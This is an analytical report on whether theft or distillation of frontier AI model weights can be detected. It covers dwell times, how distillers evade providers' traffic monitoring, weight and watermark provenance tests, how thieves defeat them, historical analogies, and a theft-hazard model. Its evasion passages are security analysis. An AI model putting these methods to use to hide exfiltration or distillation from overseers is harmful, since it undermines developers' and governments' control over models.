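*M-Trends 2025*, a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024, and that 57 per cent of victims first heard of the intrusion from someone outside. The median is low partly because it includes extortionists, who announce themselves. Spies stay hidden longer. In a campaign Google described in September 2025, suspected Chinese hackers went unnoticed in American law firms and technology companies for 393 days on average. Some victims no longer had the records that would have shown how the hackers got in.

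Even these figures are probably too low for the most skilled intruders, since they include only intrusions that somebody eventually found. A thief could copy out a 2-terabyte file in under six hours at 100 megabytes per second, so a company that detected the intruder after 11 days could be too late to stop the theft.

The delay matters because a stolen model's advantage is temporary. The best Chinese developers are about six to eight months behind the public frontier. If news of a theft took as long to come out as news of the Ding case did, those developers could have reached the stolen model's level on their own before the theft became public. The lack of any publicly known theft as of November 2026 is therefore some evidence against thefts in 2023 and 2024, but very little against thefts in 2026.

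Public silence about stolen weights is still some evidence against theft, because many people would have reasons to talk. American companies and officials have publicly named the Chinese developers they accuse of distillation, often with counts of requests, and stealing a model would be a much stronger accusation. Each additional theft would have made it more likely that an employee, a journalist or a defector exposed one. The silence is therefore stronger evidence against a long series of successful thefts than against a single recent one.

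A victim has reasons to stay silent too, and the law requires disclosure only in some cases. Listed American companies must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but the attorney general can delay the report on national security grounds. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as passed, counts stolen weights as a reportable incident only if the theft results in death or injury. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks include hackers working for states, employees under pressure, and spies hired under false identities. Companies list such risks whether or not anything has happened, so investors can learn little about past thefts from the filing.

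Personal suspicions add little evidence either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and previously worked at OpenAI, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He may be right, but a spy on the staff doesn't necessarily have access to the weights.

### Who could know about a theft

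The thief would know, but the thief may be only a small unit in an intelligence service. The service might keep the model from its own country's AI companies to protect its source. If so, those companies' executives could honestly deny the theft.

The victim may notice an intruder without being able to tell what was stolen. Staff move weights between machines as part of normal work, so a large transfer is not suspicious in itself, and an intruder using an employee's password looks like that employee. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic closed off the access the same day, but Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done. If a company can have trouble establishing the facts even when the intruder reports its own activity, it will have more trouble when the intruder is a state.

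The victim's government might learn of the theft, possibly before the company does, by intercepting the thief's messages or recruiting someone on the thief's side. But a public accusation might reveal how it found out, so it may say nothing. It may also have trouble telling the company, because few AI companies have staff with security clearances or rooms where they can discuss classified information, according to CNAS. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models with a classified annex. People without clearance have to judge the capability gap without seeing such documents.

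Other states occasionally detect what the victim misses. In 2014 Dutch intelligence officers broke into the network of a Russian hacking group and warned the United States about its attacks. The public learned of this only in 2018. Most countries can't do this and have to rely on public tests of released models and on what larger powers choose to tell them.

Someone other than China could also steal a model. The OpenAI engineer charged in October was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to The Indian Express. If a third country stole a leading model, Washington and Beijing might both miss it and keep estimating the gap as if only the two of them mattered.

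### Who sees the traffic of a distiller

A distiller's requests all pass through someone's computers, but usually no single company sees all of them. CNAS lists four kinds of clue: the content of the prompts, the identity behind the account, the network address, and the account's behaviour over time. A developer can see nearly all of this for requests sent to its own API. If the distiller uses the model through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon sees the clues instead, and it promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer.

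Intermediaries make distillers even harder to identify. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which give software developers one connection to many models, can forward requests under their own credentials and spread a customer's requests over several hosts. A distiller can also run its own router, so that no independent company knows where the requests came from. Resellers known as transfer stations sell unauthorised access to American models, mostly through servers in Hong Kong and Singapore, and mix a distiller's requests with those of ordinary customers. One of them, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal operating expenses.

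Spreading requests over many accounts makes each one look ordinary. The Alibaba-linked campaign of April to June, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days, averaged

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26

exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach in a morning. The real distribution was probably uneven, and the busiest accounts would have been easier to catch.

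Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists signs that American agencies recommend watching for, including continuous use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillers' systems adapt by switching automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and by checking the quality of the answers in case the provider has begun to degrade them.

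An intermediary can't hide prompts from whoever runs the model, because the model needs them to answer. OpenAI found one campaign through its prompts. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI says the campaign began on 1 July 2026 and used a prompting technique to expose the models' hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw up to 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. It then searched for similar prompts, found more than 15,000 users, and shut the campaign down by 28 July. OpenAI links a core group to Moonshot but isn't sure that all the users belonged together. Business Today suggests that the campaign may have helped to train Kimi K3, but the surge came more than a week after Moonshot presented that model.

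In this case detection took about four weeks, far less than in the known thefts of secrets. But OpenAI could not see whether the same group was also querying Claude or Gemini. CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes of suspicious prompts, which are short codes computed from the text, so that they can find matches without showing each other what customers wrote. It is unclear how much American privacy and competition law allows them to share. Distillers could also defeat a simple version of this system by rewording each prompt, since even a small change produces a different hash.

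Some distillation involves no suspicious traffic. If a company buys records of other people's conversations with Claude, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, the original requests came from customers doing their own work. Anthropic would have to detect the sale of the records. CNAS also points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil that developer's model. They benefit from the American model without sending it any requests.

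The Chinese government may be able to see parts of this trade that no American company can. CNAS reports that some large transfer stations route their traffic through the state-owned carriers China Telecom and China Unicom. Encryption might hide the content from the carriers, but Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the security services, which could ask the resellers for their records.

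### Testing a finished model for its origin

An investigator who can't see the theft or the traffic can run a provenance test on the finished model, which checks statistically whether it was copied from another model or trained on that model's outputs. The method depends on whether the investigator has both models' weights and whether the test is for copied weights or distillation.

With both files, the simplest approach is to compare matching blocks of numbers. Treat each block as a long list, u in one model and v in the other, and compute their cosine similarity:

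cos(u, v) = (Σ_i u_i v_i) / (√(Σ_i u_i²) × √(Σ_i v_i²)).

Identical lists score 1. Training starts from random numbers, so blocks from two separately trained models usually score close to 0. The score for two unrelated lists of n random numbers is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.00024 for a block of 4,096 by 4,096. A lightly fine-tuned copy still scores near 1 against the original, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly.

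A thief can defeat this simple comparison without harming the model by shuffling the artificial neurons within a layer and rearranging the next layer's connections to match. The model's answers stay the same, but the measured similarity falls to almost zero. Better tests therefore start by matching neurons in the two models that respond similarly to the same text.

*Independence Tests for Language Models*, by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), turns the arbitrary order of neurons into a test with a known error rate. If two models started from separate random numbers, the order of the neurons in one has nothing to do with the order in the other. The tester measures the similarity between the models as they are, then shuffles one model's neurons 99 times and measures again each time. If the original order scores higher than all 99 shuffled versions, the chance of that happening with unrelated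 models is

1 / (99 + 1) = 1%.

More shuffles allow a stricter threshold. The researchers ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The version of the test for disguised copies also separated related from unrelated models reliably, but it has no exact error rate.

Poorly chosen measures can lead to unresolved disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the weights in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns across layers. Huawei denied building on another company's model. Critics replied that the same measure gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying. That is plausible, because a model has only a few dozen layers and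 the spread often changes from first to last in a similar way across different models. An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu then supported the accusation, but gave no proof that outsiders could check. The public argument ended without an agreed answer, even though both models were open-weight and anyone could download the files.

Only the owner of a closed model has the original file. If a Chinese developer released a disguised copy of an unreleased Claude model, Anthropic could compare the two files, but others would have to trust its result unless it let a third party, such as a government institute, examine both.

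An owner can prepare for theft by planting a fingerprint, which means training its model to give a specific odd reply to each of several secret prompts. The owner can later send those prompts to a suspect model, without needing that model's weights. With ten prompts, if an unrelated model had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving each expected reply, it would give all ten once in 10^20 trials. Mistral's chief executive said that the model leaked in 2024 carried a watermark, a hidden mark that serves the same purpose.

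False alarms are therefore very rare, but a thief who expects fingerprints can hide them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods and got past all of them without needing to know the secret prompts, while keeping the models useful. If the suspect is a capable state, a test that finds no match is weak evidence of innocence.

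These weight comparisons don't work on a distilled model, because the student doesn't contain the teacher's weights. Investigators have to look for traces of the teacher's text instead.

The most reliable traces come from a watermark in the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens in a way that changes with the preceding words, and the teacher slightly favours green ones. A reader doesn't notice, but someone with the key can count. In n tokens of unmarked text about half are green, so if the tester finds g green tokens, the strength of the evidence is

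z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4).

A student model trained on watermarked text acquires a weak bias toward "green" tokens, the tokens the watermark favours. If 51 per cent of the tokens in a 100,000-token sample of its output are green, instead of the expected 50 per cent, z is 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion trials. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected such a bias in open-weight students when only 5 per cent of their training text was watermarked, with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000.

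Distillers can remove this trace too. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, by Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), found that rewriting the teacher's answers to cancel the watermark eliminated it from the student. A watermark also helps only if the owner added it before the distiller collected the outputs.

Without a watermark, investigators can study style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) trained a classifier that identified, with 97.1 per cent accuracy, which of five chatbots had written a text. But that accuracy applies to text from known chatbots, and a distilled student is a new model whose style may mix several teachers. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa and colleagues tried to identify each student's teacher from a list of candidates. Grammatical patterns were better evidence than shared words and phrases,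 which proved unreliable.

Style also can't show how the text reached the student model. A developer that trains on web pages will now pick up many chatbot answers without querying a chatbot. Kimi K3's tendency to call itself Claude doesn't show how it got Claude's text either, since the text could have come from a purchased data set or another distilled model.

### Why a secret copy escapes all of them

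All these tests need either the suspect model's weights or its answers. A state that ran a stolen model on isolated military servers would provide neither. Even if the model contained perfect fingerprints, its owner could not send it the secret prompts needed to detect them.

Owners also lose a source of warning when someone runs a stolen copy of their model. The Cipher Brief reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could detect them because their requests went through its own servers. If the hackers had used a stolen copy, Anthropic would have had no traffic to examine.

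Using the model in an attack can still leave evidence with the victim. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says that whoever breached several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Investigators might similarly find, on a victim's network, code or messages written by a stolen model. But they would first have to discover the attack, and then rule out that the attacker had used the owner's public service instead. A state that used the model only to analyse intelligence or plan research would leave even less evidence.

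The difference in computing power is just as large. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens of pre-training, and chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Building it would take about 77,000 chips for 90 days. One training pass over 6.4 billion tokens of a teacher's answers, one estimate of the size of DeepSeek's R1 set, would take 400 chips for five and a half days. One copy of a stolen 2-terabyte model needs 16 chips. The table assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

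| Trace | Building a model | Distilling a teacher into an existing model | Running one stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 77,000 for 90 days | 400 for five and a half days | 16 for as long as it runs |
| Electrical power | About 115 megawatts | About 0.6 megawatts | About 24 kilowatts |
| Requests to the owner | None | Often millions, unless bought or second-hand | None |
| Staff | Hundreds of researchers and engineers | A data and training team, and people to obtain access | The thieves and a few engineers |
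| Public release | Usual | Usual | Unnecessary |

These figures are rough. Many current models use only part of their network for each token, which reduces the compute needed for training, while reinforcement learning increases it. The difference between 77,000 chips and 16 would still be large after correcting for both. Satellites can photograph a site that draws 115 megawatts, and chip purchases on that scale leave commercial records, but nobody would notice 24 kilowatts in an ordinary office building.

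A state that ran thousands of copies would need a large data centre, but it could use one it already had. The data centre would look much the same from outside whether it ran a domestic chatbot or a stolen model. Only someone inside, or someone with access to its network, could tell the difference.

The distiller falls in between. It needs a strong base model, and outsiders can see traces of building one, but they can't tell from those traces how much the teacher model added. The distiller usually releases the resulting model, so outsiders can measure the model's capability even if they can't explain it.

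A thief could also use the stolen model to train a public one. Investigators who found the stolen model's style in the public one might conclude that the developer had distilled through fake accounts, as others have, because the text would look the same whether it came from Anthropic's servers or from a stolen copy. Only unusual details would point to theft, such as traces of a model that the owner had never let outsiders query.

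A sudden improvement is equally ambiguous. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Theft could explain this jump, but so could distillation from weaker public models followed by reinforcement learning, or five months of Zhipu's own work. Distillation is the better-supported explanation because Anthropic says Zhipu collected cyberattack skills from an older Claude model. Nobody has published evidence of theft.

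## What do earlier cases of stolen technology show?

No theft of a leading model's weights has been confirmed, so the best evidence of how much a theft helps a follower comes from other technologies. In each of the three cases below, outsiders made forecasts that historians can now compare with what happened.

| Technology | What the follower obtained | First working copy | What outsiders believed beforehand |
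|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Description of the American plutonium bomb, June 1945 | Test in August 1949, 50 months later | Bomb most likely in mid-1953 |
| Soviet Tu-4 bomber | Intact American B-29s, from July 1944 | First flight in May 1947, 34 months later | Soviet industry could not copy a B-29 |
| Pakistani centrifuges | German designs, late 1974 | First enriched uranium in April 1978, about 40 months later | Pakistani bomb many years away |

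### The forecast for the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the American forecasts that preceded it. In October 1946 analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, they gave mid-1953 again in September 1949, three days before President Truman announced that the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

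The analysts had almost no direct information about Soviet reactors, so they relied on estimates of Soviet uranium and on America's own experience. In a June 1947 report, they assumed that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had taken about 31 months to get from that reactor to their first bomb test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit".

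This worst case was nearly right. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, and the test followed 32 months later. The Soviet project therefore took almost exactly as long as the American one to get from reactor to bomb. The worst-case date was a few months too late, mainly because the reactor had started earlier than the analysts assumed. The most probable date, mid-1953, was 46 months too late. To arrive at it, the analysts had to expect the Soviet project to go less than half as fast as the American one.

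### Uranium, effort and skill

The analysts expected a slow project mainly because of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich ore in the Soviet Union, and the Americans and British had taken control of most sources elsewhere. The analysts also thought that export controls were leaving Soviet laboratories short of equipment. Some reports seemed to confirm that the project was in trouble. The July 1948 forecast, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentions that the Soviet leadership had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" the previous summer.

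Other evidence pointed the opposite way. From December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the factory was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. Within weeks it was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The analysts worked out that the Soviet Union appeared to be building two large reactors, then rejected the idea because they estimated that its uranium reserves were too small to supply them. Steury finds it incredible that they gave the calcium so little weight.

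The Soviet Union was short of uranium at first, but it overcame the shortage. Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in August 1945 Soviet leaders didn't know where their uranium would come from. In 1946 they found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Soviet scientists had also found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, estimated saved a year in building the first reactor. Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

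Many Western officers and politicians also underrated Soviet physicists. In 1941, before any stolen document reached them, two of them calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right material. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without espionage, though more slowly.

### What the spies added

The first important document to reach Moscow was a 1941 British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. The most useful source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, who described the plutonium bomb in detail in June 1945. Kurchatov also learned from Los Alamos intelligence that a plutonium bomb had to be set off by implosion, in which explosives around the core squeeze it from all sides. He could then follow the American route and explore fewer alternatives. Even so, his deputy Yulii Khariton and his colleagues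 checked everything themselves because they could not be sure Fuchs's description was reliable.

Holloway believes that the stolen secrets saved the Soviets "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). American analysts had allowed for no saving. Steury notes that in July 1950, months after a British court had convicted Fuchs, they still saw no Soviet benefit from spying on the bomb project.

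Espionage alone can't explain the 46-month error. Unless it saved the Soviet Union more than two years, at least 22 months of the error, nearly half, came from misjudging uranium, effort and skill. If it saved exactly two years, the Soviet Union would have tested its bomb in August 1951 without it, still 22 months before the date forecast as most probable. If it saved only one, 34 months of the error had other causes.

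This subtraction is rough because the causes overlapped. The reactor that made the plutonium for the bomb did not start until June 1948, and stolen designs could not replace the plutonium. The designs saved time only on steps that would otherwise have held up the whole project. Public information also helped. The American government published a technical history of its project in 1945, and Hiroshima had proved that a bomb would work.

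Historians disagree about how to judge the forecast. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises Vince Houghton's view that atomic intelligence failed because no single authority ran it after the war. Fay (2014) objects in a history thesis that intelligence estimates are not meant to predict events. That is a fair defence of giving a range, but the test came before the earliest date in the range. British intelligence also based its estimate mainly on uranium but expected the bomb in January 1951, so concern about uranium did not have to lead to a forecast of 1953.

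### A bomber and a centrifuge

The Soviet Union acquired the B-29, the most advanced bomber of the Second World War, by keeping American aircraft that came down on its territory. Three landed there in 1944 after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), engineers took one apart and measured, weighed and photographed every piece, and hundreds of factories learned to make the parts. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium to American thicknesses, so Tupolev's team had to recalculate the strength of each part. The team already had a suitable engine, because Soviet factories had built American engines under licence for years.

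The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew 23 months after Stalin ordered it. *An American in Moscow*, published by the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium, explains that the Soviet air force had not expected to have its own long-range heavy bomber before the early 1950s, so the captured aircraft saved several years. A German newspaper reported the project in November 1946, but most aviation experts dismissed the story because they thought Soviet industry was too backward, even though the Soviet government had tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes that year. When three of the bombers flew over a Moscow air show in August 1947, Western observers first assumed they were the three captured ones. Then an airliner with a B-29's wings and tail flew past, and they realised that Soviet factories were making the parts.

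A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. In late 1974 Khan spent 16 days translating two advanced German centrifuge designs. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), which summarises a British government file, blames Dutch security for showing him secrets he wasn't cleared to see and letting him take documents home. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that he left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

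Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium 28 months later, but a bomb took much longer. His designs lacked a Dutch solution to vibrations that could wreck the machines, so his team had to find its own. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) reports that Khan later said his team produced weapons-grade uranium in early 1983 and had a bomb ready in December 1984. Khan liked to boast, but Laufer also says Pakistan first had enough uranium for a bomb in the mid-1980s.

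American analysts expected Pakistan to build a plutonium bomb, which would require a plant that France had agreed to sell it. On 26 April 1978, about three weeks after Khan's first success, a CIA study concluded that even a crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away". *Nationalistic Pakistani Officials Insisted That Their Country had an Unfettered Right* (2010), from the National Security Archive, includes this study and later forecasts. Also in 1978, British customs officers noticed suspicious purchases, which led to the discovery of the centrifuge programme. By January 1979 American analysts thought that Pakistan could test a uranium bomb by 1983, and more likely in 1984. They had been wrong about Pakistan's route to a bomb, but if Khan's date is right, they forecast its pace very accurately once they knew the route.

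### Why stolen designs often disappoint

In all three cases the follower ended up with a working copy. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying has become much harder. Scholars had generally assumed that a latecomer has an advantage because it can use the leader's research without paying for it. Gilli and Gilli accept that this could work for simpler technology, as when Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War. Weapons have since become exponentially more complex, and they argue that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Their main modern case is China's effort to match American stealth fighters.

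Stolen designs are hard to use because they leave out what engineers learn through years of testing, such as how to make the many interdependent parts of a modern fighter work together. Gilli and Gilli write in War on the Rocks that extremely small mistakes can make the whole system fail. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they give the example of jet engines, where a 0.1 per cent chance of failure is too high for a fighter that has only one. An imitator therefore needs an industry and experience close to the leader's before it can use the leader's secrets. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) likewise says that foreign innovations are hard to absorb without the tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, of the place they came from.

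China's theft of data on the American F-35 fighter partly fits this argument. Ingenium says that China seems to have downloaded a great deal of this data in 2007. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, first flew in 2011, but the Chinese air force received none until 2016. Nobody outside China knows how much the stolen data contributed to the J-20, so these dates can't show whether the theft saved time.

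Robert Farley, who writes on military affairs, objected to the comparison because the *Dreadnought* combined existing techniques and the American F-22 did not, so Germany had an easier task than China. If so, the two examples can't isolate the effect of growing complexity. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) adds that export controls and intellectual-property law keep parts of the necessary industry out of China's reach, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about technology that states sell willingly. Policy may therefore explain some of China's delay. The Tu-4 supports this point, since its engine came from an industry that had learned from American licences.

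*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, an American non-profit that advises the government, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology. But it also lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology as one of that strategy's limits. These findings are compatible, because a follower may get most of its equipment by imitation and still fail to match the leader's best.

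### Which case do stolen weights resemble?

The closest match to stolen weights is the captured bombers themselves, before anyone copied them. Soviet pilots could fly them almost at once, and one stayed in use for nearly a decade. Making more took two years and hundreds of factories. A weights thief only has to duplicate a file, which mostly removes the wait between theft and working copy that lasted around three or four years in all these cases.

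Gilli and Gilli's argument is about manufacturing, so it applies to the chips that run a stolen model but not to running the model. A follower without an advanced industry can't make those chips from stolen drawings, so a thief that lacks them has to buy, smuggle or rent them. From 1997 Khan's network sold Libya finished centrifuges and thousands of parts, and later bomb blueprints. Libya still gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 without a bomb, partly because of political pressure and a seized shipment. By contrast, a state with no more expertise than Libya had could be using the leader's technology within days if it had a stolen model and a few rented servers.

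Building a better model is closer to what Kurchatov and Khan had to do. The older cases suggest that stealing weights has a disadvantage here, because in those cases the work of copying also taught the copier. Building the Tu-4 forced the whole Soviet aircraft industry, from design offices to the smallest suppliers, to learn modern methods. Khariton's team checked Fuchs's information step by step and came to understand the bomb well enough to go further. Soviet physicists then had no useful intelligence on hydrogen bomb design, and Fuchs's reports on early American ideas were misleading. They still tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans, compared with a lag of four years for the first atomic bomb.

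A thief who only runs a stolen model learns no such lesson. If the Soviet Union had received finished bombs in 1945, it would have been a nuclear power four years earlier but might have been slower to develop the hydrogen bomb. A thief would learn more from stolen training methods, because its engineers would have to make them work. The comparison fails if the model can do much of the research itself, since a bomb or aircraft could not help design its successor.

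The comparison also fails when the follower is already close to the leader. In 1945 the Soviet Union had no reactor and hardly any uranium, whereas the best Chinese developers already train models that are only months behind the best publicly released ones. They have much of the know-how that Gilli and Gilli say doesn't transfer. They could probably learn from a stolen model more easily than Pakistan learned from stolen centrifuge technology, but they also have less to gain.

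Stolen technologies also differ in how long they stay useful. The first Soviet bomb was about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, and it permanently ended the American nuclear monopoly. The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, became outdated quickly, as AI models do. In 1951, while Soviet regiments were flying the Tu-4, Soviet-built jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea.

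These three cases probably make theft look more useful than it usually is. Historians write about them because the copies worked and became public, and they write less about stolen designs that were never used. Successful thefts that nobody discovered are also missing, so the average usefulness of theft is unknown.

States that copied earlier technologies also had to make or buy unusual materials and equipment long before they had a working product. The Soviet Union needed tons of pure calcium for its reactors and tried to buy American tyres for its bomber, and Pakistan ordered special electrical equipment for its centrifuges. Outsiders saw signs of all three projects while there was still time to act, though they misread the calcium and the tyres. A state that stole weights and already had the chips would have nothing comparable to buy.

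## How does possible theft change an estimate of how close a project is to a threshold?

An outsider who can't tell whether a follower has stolen the leader's model can still calculate how much the possibility of theft should change a forecast. Suppose the leader has just built a model that crosses a threshold, such as the ability to carry out major cyberattacks unaided. The follower can keep developing its own models, with or without distillation, until one crosses too, or it can steal the leader's model and cross at once.

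### A model with two routes

Suppose the follower would cross the threshold by its own work L months after the leader. Let h be the theft hazard, the chance per month that the follower acquires the leader's weights if it has not already done so. The probability of theft over several months is less than the sum of the monthly hazards, because each month's hazard applies only if no theft has happened before. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 per cent a month, which amounts to a probability of about 11 per cent over a year.

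The simplest version assumes that h is constant, that it applies only from the day the leader crosses, and that the thief can use the model at once. The chance that the follower has stolen nothing after t months is then e^(−ht). The chance that it crosses early, at some moment before month L, is

P = 1 − e^(−hL).

The follower is still behind at month t only if it has not yet stolen the model. Adding up that probability over every moment from 0 to L gives the mean lag:

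M = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h.

For example, if the lag is six months and the hazard is 5 per cent a month, hL is 0.3, the chance of early arrival is 26 per cent, and the mean lag is 5.2 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a similar lag of six and a half months for the best Chinese models. The hazard is an assumption, because nobody has measured it.

### What the average hides

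The risk of theft reduces the follower's mean lag from 6 months to 5.2, or by about 25 days, but almost none of the possible outcomes are close to that mean. There is a 74 per cent chance that the follower takes the full six months and a 26 per cent chance that it arrives sooner, after 2.9 months on average. The chance that it arrives within the first month is 5 per cent. A planner who is given only the mean can't see this spread. The American forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb had a similar weakness, since they gave a most probable date and made no allowance for espionage.

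If six months pass and nobody has noticed a theft, the estimate should fall. Let d be the share of thefts that the analyst would have heard about by then. The chance that a theft has happened anyway is

(1 − d)P / (1 − dP).

If d is one half, hearing of no theft lowers the chance from 26 to 15 per cent. The right value of d depends on who is making the estimate. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), reports a poll of ten participants at a security workshop, who gave a 46.9 per cent chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month. But the government might tell nobody, and if only a tenth of thefts became public within six months, the absence of public reports would lower the chance only from 26 to 24 per cent.

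More thieves raise the risk quickly. With n equally able states acting independently, the chance that at least one arrives early is

1 − e^(−nhL).

For three states this is 59 per cent, although each state's mean lag is still 5.2 months. A gap measured between two countries leaves out this risk, which matters most for thresholds that are dangerous whoever crosses them. The number of interested states may also grow. In the RAND framework *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that a capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, so more actors find it worth acquiring.

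A longer lead also gives thieves more time. If the follower needs twelve months instead of six, its chance of arriving early rises to 45 per cent, and its mean lag rises by less than four months, to 9 months. However far behind the follower is, its mean lag can't exceed 1/h, which is 20 months at a hazard of 5 per cent a month. At that hazard, a state three years behind has an 83 per cent chance of arriving early, if it has the chips to run the stolen weights.

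### How large the hazard might be

The public record contains no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, but this only weakly constrains h, the monthly hazard of theft. If every theft in the last three years had become public in that time, a hazard of up to about 8 per cent a month would still have left at least a 5 per cent chance of no known theft. That limit rises to 17 per cent if half of thefts became public, and to 83 per cent if one in ten did. The record is therefore compatible with a hazard of 5 per cent a month, and with much higher or lower ones.

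On *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a page on the forecasting website Metaculus, six people gave a median chance of 65 per cent that someone would steal or leak a leading developer's weights before 2030. If the risk is constant over the five years from December 2024, that is about 1.7 per cent a month. In another workshop poll that Dean reports, from November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. If "most likely" means a chance above 50 per cent, that implies a risk of at least 1.1 per cent a month.

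If the chance of theft is 1.7 per cent a month, a follower six months behind would have about a 10 per cent chance of arriving early. That could be too high, because both questions counted events other than one state stealing the leader's best model, and the Metaculus question also counted leaks of weaker models. It could also be too low, because a five-year average hides any rise near the end, when the models are more valuable, and forecasters on a public site have little reason to count thefts that nobody would discover. The evidence is also limited, since it comes from six forecasters and a workshop of security specialists.

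### Relaxing the assumptions

The table changes the illustrative case one assumption at a time, keeping L at six months.

| Change | Chance of early arrival | Mean lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None (hazard of 5% a month) | 26% | 5.2 |
| Hazard of 1% | 6% | 5.8 |
| Hazard of 1% or 9%, equally likely | 24% | 5.2 |
| Hazard rises from 5% to 15% after two months | 50% | 4.6 |
| 20% chance that the thief takes the model on the first day | 41% | 4.1 |
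| Thief needs two months to put the model to use | 18% | 5.6 |
| Thief has too few chips to matter | 0% | 6.0 |

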